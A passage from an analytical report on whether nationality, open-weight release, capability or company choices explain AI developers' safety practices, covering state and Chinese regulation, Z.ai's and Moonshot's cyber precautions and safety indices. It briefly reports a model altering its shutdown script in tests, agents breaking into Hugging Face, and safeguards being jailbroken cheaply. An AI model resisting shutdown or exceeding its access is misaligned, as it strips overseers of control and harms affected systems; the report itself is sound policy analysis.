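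A law that treats open and closed releases alike helps explain why the American companies in the safety index had all published dangerous-capability evaluations when none of the others had published comparable ones. It also helps explain why Meta assessed both its closed and its open models in 2026.

SB 53 can't be the whole explanation, though. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were publishing such evaluations before it existed. Meta also summarised its safety tests for Muse Glimmer, which is small enough that the law may well not require a report. xAI's grade for risk assessment was well below Anthropic's, although both companies are subject to the same law.

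Because of its size limits, SB 53 also treats developers differently for reasons other than country or openness. On the estimate above, V3 used about a thirtieth of the computing needed to fall under the law. An American company with a similarly small model would also be outside it. A foreign developer that exceeded both limits and served Californians could in principle be covered, although California would find it much harder to collect a fine from a company in Hangzhou than from one in San Francisco.

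New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, follows California's approach for large developers. It takes effect in January 2027 and requires them to report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California's SB 53 usually allows 15 days. Illinois's SB 315 is a third state measure aimed at frontier developers.

### Washington's accord

Federal policy relies more on agreements. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, under the accord they signed with President Trump in September. The six are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

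All six members agreed to the same steps, though their release strategies differ. Nvidia publishes the weights of its flagship, Meta and Google release both open and closed models, and Anthropic publishes no weights. If Nvidia hires a serious auditor and DeepSeek doesn't, nationality would explain the difference better than release strategy. But the commitments are voluntary, and in early December nobody could yet judge the audits.

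The accord covers how companies govern themselves but doesn't settle when an American company may publish weights. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) describes American open releases as voluntary and one-off. It proposes protecting laboratories from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. That would give the United States a rule written specifically for open weights, which SB 53 is not.

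Open weights already make one kind of government review easier. A federal evaluator needs a company's cooperation to examine a closed model without its filters. CAISI could download GLM-5.2 without that cooperation, but only once the model was available to everyone.

### What China regulates

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The provider is responsible for what the service produces, whoever built the underlying model. The rules do not cover companies that develop a model without offering it to the mainland public.

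The duty to comply therefore depends on hosting, much as hosted safeguards do, and putting weights on an international download site does not by itself trigger it. DeepSeek has to comply because it runs a public app. So does ByteDance, whose flagship model is closed, and so does any Chinese company that builds a public chatbot on a downloaded copy of Qwen.

Webster argues that Beijing certainly has the power, legal or otherwise, to stop companies from releasing model weights, and must have judged that DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 were acceptable. He doubts that fear of dissidents would lead Beijing to block releases, because anyone trying to reach many people online in China must pass through several layers of identity checks and surveillance. He finds a serious cyber threat to Chinese interests a more plausible reason.

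### Framework 3.0 on open and closed models

China's most detailed official treatment of open weights is a guidance document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0. The standards committee TC260 drafted it with research institutes and companies, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

TC260 criticizes both kinds of release. With closed models, the developer alone designs the safeguards, and the rules are opaque, hard for outsiders to audit and impossible for users to adjust. With open models, people can remove, weaken or bypass the safeguards, and the developer can't fix every copy. Western researchers make a similar comparison, but they usually put less emphasis on the drawbacks of closed models.

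The framework grades risk by a system's intended use, level of intelligence and scale of use. It also divides responsibility among a model's developers, service providers and users. This division suits open weights fairly well, because anyone running a downloaded copy has duties too. The framework's examples of unexpected behaviour include models that alter or disable the script meant to shut them down, as V4 Pro did in Concordia AI's tests. It also lists other countries' export controls among the risks to AI's supply chain, which is a more distinctly national concern.

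In a state television interview, 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng says that the document isn't mandatory but gives regulators a standard to measure companies against. A longer copy of the interview, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), adds that version 3.0 identifies prohibited conduct in downloading and using open-source models. Much of that burden falls on users, whom developers can least control after release.

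A Chinese company might treat such guidance as close to compulsory, since the regulator that oversees its app also supervised the drafting. That would be a real effect of nationality, but hard to measure, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is acting out of caution or conviction.

### Political content

Nationality affects how models behave most clearly through rules on political content. China's 2023 measures require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state. No American or EU law requires anything similar. Writing about version 2.0 of the framework, the Carnegie Endowment called the Communist Party's focus on the risks of information content unwavering.

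A 2024 Chinese technical standard for public AI services required each provider to have a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, covering political subjects as well as terrorism, violence and discrimination. The model had to refuse at least 95% of a sample from that bank. It also had to answer at least 95% of a second set, which included acceptable questions about Chinese politics and history, so a provider couldn't pass by refusing everything.

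Release strategy makes little difference to whether a developer must satisfy a regulator before offering a chatbot to the public. DeepSeek and ByteDance both must satisfy the same regulator in mainland China, even though DeepSeek publishes its flagship's weights and ByteDance doesn't. Anthropic and Nvidia have no such duty in the United States. Nationality ($n$) accounts for nearly all of the gap on this measure.

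The effect also reaches further than a hosted filter. Webster notes that Chinese models have some political discipline built into their weights, so someone in the United States who downloads one gets part of a Chinese legal requirement with it. Open weights also let users remove some of this discipline. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained further to answer questions about censored topics.

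Whether this counts as safety practice depends on who is judging. Webster points out that Mandarin generally uses the same word for safety and security, and a Chinese regulator would see political stability as part of both. Refusing to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests does nothing to stop a biological attack, and it earns no credit on any of the scorecards above.

The rules still help explain Chinese developers' other choices. A company that can build a question bank, train a model to refuse and check the result against a legal minimum has most of the skills it needs to do the same for questions about weapons. If it does much less about weapons, lack of ability is a weak explanation. The difference is probably that the company could lose its licence to operate if it fails to meet the legal minimum, but has so far faced few consequences for weak safeguards on weapons.

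### Does law make country decisive?

Nationality seems to explain developers' safety practice well if we look only at what governments have demanded. American companies published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, Chinese companies label AI content because a national standard requires it, and Chinese services refuse political questions that American ones answer. None of these practices depends much on whether a developer publishes its model weights.

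But many of the rules don't follow headquarters, and some treat open releases differently. The table compares them on those two points.

| Rule | Force in December 2026 | Reaches foreign developers? | Does publishing weights change the duty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ordinary models | Binding | Yes | Yes, less documentation |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Binding | Yes | No, but compliance is harder |
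| California's SB 53 | Binding | In principle, above the size limits | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No foreign company has joined | No, for the steps due in December |
| China's rules on public services | Binding | If they serve the mainland public | Yes, bare weights are mostly outside |
| China's Framework 3.0 | Guidance | Mainly domestic | It lists separate risks for each |

Only the accord and Framework 3.0 mainly concern a country's own companies. The EU and Chinese rules on this list formally apply to any company that enters the market. In practice, Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their services in mainland China, so Chinese content law hardly affects them, while Chinese developers' models are available in Europe. The country effect from content law therefore depends partly on which markets developers compete in.

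Rules also influence companies that no regulator has publicly pursued. The four risks in DeepSeek's December policy, as 程 lists them, are nearly the same as the four that METR's example framework takes from the EU Code, except that the Code also includes radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's definition of loss of control also matches the Code's almost phrase for phrase. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that hasn't signed the Code, has adopted some of its language, perhaps to prepare for European enforcement or just because the text was useful.

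Law seems to explain what companies publish and what they have to block on public services better than how well their models resist attack. Anthropic and xAI are both subject to SB 53, but FAR.AI broke xAI's Grok 4.5 cheaply and found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. SB 53 requires companies to describe their safeguards and keep their promises, but it doesn't set a minimum standard for those safeguards.

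Changes in the law could also make the two explanations harder to separate. Shen (2026) quotes Mark Witzke, a researcher on US-China technology policy, who thinks China may decide that models with the cyber and biological risks of Anthropic's Mythos are too dangerous to release, especially openly. If Beijing banned open releases of such models, DeepSeek and Moonshot would keep their strongest weights private and gain all the hosted safeguards that closed developers have. Researchers comparing developers afterwards might credit release strategy for the improvement, although a national government would have caused it.

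## Do capability, customers or company choices explain more than either?

Anthropic and xAI are both American, keep their flagship models closed and fall under SB 53, so neither release strategy nor nationality can explain why Anthropic tests and protects its models so much more thoroughly. The Future of Life Institute's summer index gives a rough idea of how much variation of this kind remains. If total variation is the sum of the nine companies' squared distances from the average score of 1.27, about 51% of it comes from the gap between the American companies and the rest, 45% from differences among the five American companies, and 4% from differences among the other four.

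If Meta counts as closed and Alibaba as open, the American companies are also the closed ones. Release strategy and nationality together then account for about half of the variation in safety practice, though this estimate is very rough because there are only nine companies. The other half needs a different explanation, and the first half might too, because the American companies also tend to have more capable models and different customers.

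### Two models from Z.ai

A developer may take more care because its models have become more dangerous. Z.ai is a good test of this because it released two models two months apart without changing its country or its general policy of publishing weights. According to Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, the newer model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, so all the improvement came from later training.

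Dataconomy reports that paying subscribers got Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 13 June 2026, and CAISI dates the open-weight release to 16 June, three days later. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking skills. The table shows how much those skills had grown in Z.ai's own tests.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws in software | 77.2% | 84.5% |
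| ExploitBench: exploiting flaws in hardened software | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym: exploits built within six hours, out of 869 tasks | 39 | 130 |

The model was only slightly better at finding flaws, but much better at exploiting them. Z.ai wrote that this ability had developed "faster than we expected". Axios reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks, so the company was presumably surprised by the model's skill at exploitation rather than its hacking skill in general.

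During the delay, Z.ai gave selected security partners access to the model in controlled settings. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that it also described three protections: screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work, and training the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the last is built into the weights that people download.

It is much less clear what the partners found. Z.ai's model page gives scores on 16 benchmarks but no results from the safety evaluation. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that trials with two universities and several Chinese security firms found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects. Those trials are good evidence of the model's capability, but they don't test whether its safeguards would stop a criminal from using it to find such flaws.

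The two-week delay ended on 28 August, and by 29 September Fasano and colleagues had described the model as released. They got past its safeguards with simple techniques, so the delay doesn't seem to have produced strong protection. Z.ai had also announced the length of the delay in advance, which suggests it didn't expect the evaluation to change its mind.

Still, Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights, publicly citing safety, which it hadn't done for GLM-5.2. A researcher at Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly justifying a delay this way. Z.ai also seems to have treated its models differently according to their strength. It published the weights of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion parameters, while the full model's weights were still private, according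 to the newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

Capability is the most natural explanation, but other things also changed between June and August. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and the Trump administration appeared to be considering rules for open models. Z.ai may have been reacting partly to the publicity.

### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot responded to a similar increase in capability by changing the model itself. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's ability to find and exploit flaws kept rising as Moonshot trained it further. The company attributed this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

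Moonshot then measured the effect using recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, the core of many operating systems. The model received the source code, a short hint and a working copy of the program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results for four models.

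| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| A version of K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Removing the data doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but reduced its gain over K3 by only about a sixth of the roughly 57 points it would otherwise have been. Someone who downloads K3.1 Pro still gets a far better hacking tool than K3.

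AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes the company as aiming not to publish weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", a more modest goal than making the model harmless. Moonshot said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The cuts also moved the model from above DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash to below it, which could lower its cyber risk level from L2 to L1 under DeepSeek's policy.

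These percentages come from Moonshot's in-house test and shouldn't be read as general success rates. Kimi K3 achieved this kind of control over a program in a third of Moonshot's tasks, but in none of ExploitBench's 41 tasks in the joint British and American evaluation. Moonshot's test seems considerably easier, perhaps because of the hints. The comparison between the two versions of K3.1 Pro is more useful than either score alone.

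The Moonshot case, like the comparison between Z.ai's models, holds country and release strategy fixed. In both cases, a Chinese company that publishes weights took a new precaution when its model became much better at hacking. That counts against the idea that publishing weights, or being Chinese, makes a company indifferent to risk. The two precautions were very different in kind, though. Z.ai's delay ended after two weeks, while Moonshot's data removal affects every copy of its model.

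### Did closed labs just get there first?

American closed developers reached advanced capabilities earlier, so their stricter practice might have little to do with being closed or American. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it was the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without help. Trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software before criminals had a comparable model. OpenAI also gave a limited group of partners access to its strongest models first.

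If capability is what matters, open developers should adopt the same practices once they catch up. This requires an estimate of how far behind they are. UK AISI compared open models with older closed ones on two kinds of test:

- On 70 short tasks, each covering a specific cyber skill, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.
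- On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been at the frontier even when it came out.

The institute therefore estimates an overall lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It gave less weight to the simulated attacks because it used fewer of them. It may have slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

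The lag may not keep shrinking. The institute finished this work before any open model had matched the large jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a different index from the research group Epoch AI and puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. Fasano and colleagues instead compare GLM-5.3's exploit-building with that of Mythos Preview, which was only about four months older.

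The recent precautions fit a lag of several months rather well. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April, Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 in August and Moonshot announced its cuts in October. Reaching the capability first looks like a better explanation for this practice than being closed.

Capability is a poor explanation for safety frameworks. Anthropic published its first in September 2023 and DeepSeek published its policy 39 months later, in December 2026. Even a ten-month capability lag would leave 29 of those months unexplained. The lag was probably longer in 2023, and these estimates cover only cyber skills, but DeepSeek was competing with OpenAI's reasoning models almost two years before it published its policy. Anthropic also wrote its framework well before any model could do what Mythos Preview did. At most, it was responding to dangerous capabilities it expected, and that expectation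 depended partly on what its leaders believed.

Capability doesn't explain published evaluations very well either. In 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to test how harmful it could become, although the model was only roughly as capable as o4-mini. CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to be similar overall to GPT-5.2, which is considerably stronger than o4-mini, but there is no sign that Z.ai did comparable testing before publishing its model. If capability alone determined how much a developer tests, GLM-5.2 should have received more testing than gpt-oss.

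### Capability isn't independent either

Even where a developer's capability explains a precaution, that capability may depend on the developer's country. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Z.ai has said it trained some models on Huawei chips instead. If those limits keep Chinese developers a few months behind, the developers can argue that a release adds little to what closed models already offer. Moonshot's justification for K3.1 Pro depends on being behind. Anthropic could not have made the same argument for Mythos Preview because there was no stronger public model.

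Governments also respond differently to the same capability. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5, a safeguarded successor to Mythos, on national security grounds within days of its release in June 2026, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol. An American lab therefore had reasons for caution at this level of capability that Z.ai did not.

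China has since moved in the same direction. The week before Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, Beijing proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for discovering vulnerabilities. AsiaOne reports that the draft was still open for comment. Publishing a model for the whole world to download might well count as exporting it, so Moonshot had some legal reason to be careful. But it must have removed the training data well before that week, so the published draft can't have prompted the decision. (Moonshot could have known what was coming.)

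Capability may explain when a developer becomes worried, but release strategy limits how it can respond. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploitation, and they can keep that rule for as long as they like. Z.ai could restrict access only until it published the weights. An open-weight developer's main options for a lasting restriction are to change the training or withhold the weights.

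A company may also close a model because it has become especially capable or valuable. Alibaba and Meta both publish weaker models while keeping their best ones closed. Closed models would then look better tested partly because companies had chosen to close the most dangerous ones.

### Who pays for the model

A company's customers better explain how much it discloses. In the 2025 transparency index, the four companies that sell mainly to businesses got about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing what goes into a model, such as data and computing power. Stanford CRFM classes two of those nine as consumer companies and seven as hybrids that serve both markets.

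The top three companies in the index, IBM, Writer and AI21, all sell mainly to businesses, although they differ in country and release strategy. IBM and Meta are both American and both counted as open in this index, so neither nationality nor release strategy can explain why IBM scored more than 60 points higher. The average for all 13 companies was 41, but the ten outside the top three averaged about 30. Those ten include open and closed developers from the United States, China and France.

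Changes in scores over time support the same conclusion. Of the nine companies that Stanford CRFM scored in both 2024 and 2025, IBM and Writer improved and the other seven fell, Mistral by 37 points. The researchers had made their requirements stricter, so IBM and Writer probably did more to meet them in 2025 than in 2024.

Business customers might have this effect because they can refuse to sign a contract without documentation. A bank that builds a product on someone else's model could face lawsuits over the model's training data, and its auditors may want documentation. Someone asking a free chatbot for a recipe has neither the reason nor the bargaining power to demand a list of training data.

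But business customers mostly ask about risks to themselves. A bank suffers far more if its model leaks account details than if a stranger uses another copy to work on a biological weapon. IBM fits this pattern, since it leads the transparency index but is missing from METR's list of companies with safety frameworks. Customer demand seems to explain why IBM documents its models so well, but it gives little reason to expect dangerous-capability evaluations.

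IBM, Writer and AI21 may also disclose more because none of them has the most capable general model, so a rival would gain less from knowing how they train. This effect can't be separated from that of customers using Stanford CRFM's figures alone. All three companies also prepared their own reports for the researchers, which tends to raise scores. Preparing a report can't be the main reason for their higher scores, since Meta and OpenAI did so too and scored much lower.

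Release strategy may also affect which customers a company attracts. Businesses that want to keep data on their own machines have good reason to choose open weights, and they could then ask for documentation. This might explain part of IBM's score, but the explanation doesn't fit Writer, whose models are closed, or Meta, which published weights for years without developing IBM's documentation habits.

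Country could also matter through customers, if Chinese businesses ask their suppliers for different things. The index has no Chinese company in its top group to compare with IBM. Alibaba runs a large cloud business but scored only 26, which suggests that having business customers isn't enough for a high score. It is hard to say whether that result reflects China or Alibaba without knowing what those customers asked for.

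### xAI and Anthropic

Differences in customers or capability can't easily explain the safety gap between xAI and Anthropic. Anthropic scored 2.01 points higher than xAI in the Future of Life Institute's summer index, much more than the gap between the American average and everyone else's. Yet their models were close in general ability when GLM-5.3 came out, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 63 on Artificial Analysis's index and Grok 4.6 scoring 61.

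| | Anthropic | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations of biological and cyberattack risk | Published | Published |
| Evaluations of whether a model can automate AI research | Published | No data |
| Safety framework | Fairly detailed, with a commitment to outside audits | Has thresholds, but no procedure linking them to release decisions |
| Grade for governance and accountability | B | F |

Both companies publish something in the areas that get the most attention, and they differ largely in how far they go beyond those areas. Anthropic also tests for scheming, meaning a model's pursuit of hidden aims, and the institute credits it with a serious effort to draw out what its models can do. Anthropic also publishes its models' system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and a description of how the models should behave.

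xAI's thresholds are the more worrying gap. A threshold is useful only if crossing it changes something. The institute found no procedure at xAI that connects a breach to the decision to deploy, so xAI could in principle measure a dangerous ability, report it accurately and release the model anyway.

Anthropic answered the institute's survey and xAI didn't, which probably widened the gap between them. But Anthropic also did much better in the transparency index, for which neither company submitted a report. Anthropic's models also did much better in FAR.AI's tests, so the companies differ in more than what they report about themselves.

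Anthropic is still not a model of good practice. Its highest grade in any domain was a B+, and its grade for existential safety was a D+. The institute wants the company to restore its pledge to pause and to replace qualitative thresholds with measurable ones. The comparison shows only how much two companies can differ under the same national law and with the same release strategy.

### Staff, beliefs and commercial pressure

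Why companies choose differently is harder to establish. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, which would explain many of the gaps in xAI's testing. But the institute gives no headcounts that would let us compare companies. A small team may also result from a company's priorities rather than cause them. xAI can afford to train models that compete with Anthropic's, so it could presumably afford to hire more people to test them.

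Founders' beliefs probably matter, but their public statements are an unreliable guide to what they believe. The institute found that reassuring messages from the leaders of xAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind didn't match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. Mistral's words and conduct are more consistent, since its leaders play down extreme risks and the company came last. That fits the idea that beliefs shape practice, though leaders might also play down risks because their company has done little about them.

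Decisions that cost money are better evidence. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. It is difficult to explain this by American law or closed weights, since xAI was seeking defence partnerships under the same conditions. Mistral, which is French and publishes weights, was seeking them too. (Anthropic does other military work, and the institute's reviewers criticised it for that.)

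Commercial pressure affects all these companies, so it explains the changes they share, such as weakened promises to pause, better than it explains the differences between them. But the pressure may be different for a company that is catching up. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's restricted access to Mythos, and argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too. On Artificial Analysis's tests, GLM-5.3 cost $0.68 per task, compared with $2.34 for Claude Opus 5. A company that attracts customers with low prices and wide availability loses more of its appeal by restricting access than Anthropic does.

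Some of what looks like company culture may be national. The institute made the same criticism of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, that their ratings largely reflected China's regulatory environment rather than their own leadership on safety. Its reviewers called total deference to government guidance on extreme risks "complete passivity". Three companies with different owners and release strategies could have adopted this attitude independently, but their shared political setting is a likelier explanation.

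This might also explain why the Chinese companies' scores are so close together, differing by at most 0.41 points, compared with 2.01 for the American ones. If Chinese developers mainly do what regulators ask, their own choices would affect their scores less, while American law has left Anthropic and xAI free to adopt very different practices. The narrow range could equally result from the grading, since all three Chinese companies are near the bottom of the scale and can't fall much further. DeepSeek's new policy and Moonshot's decision to cut its training data both go beyond what Chinese law is known to require, so the range may widen in the next edition.
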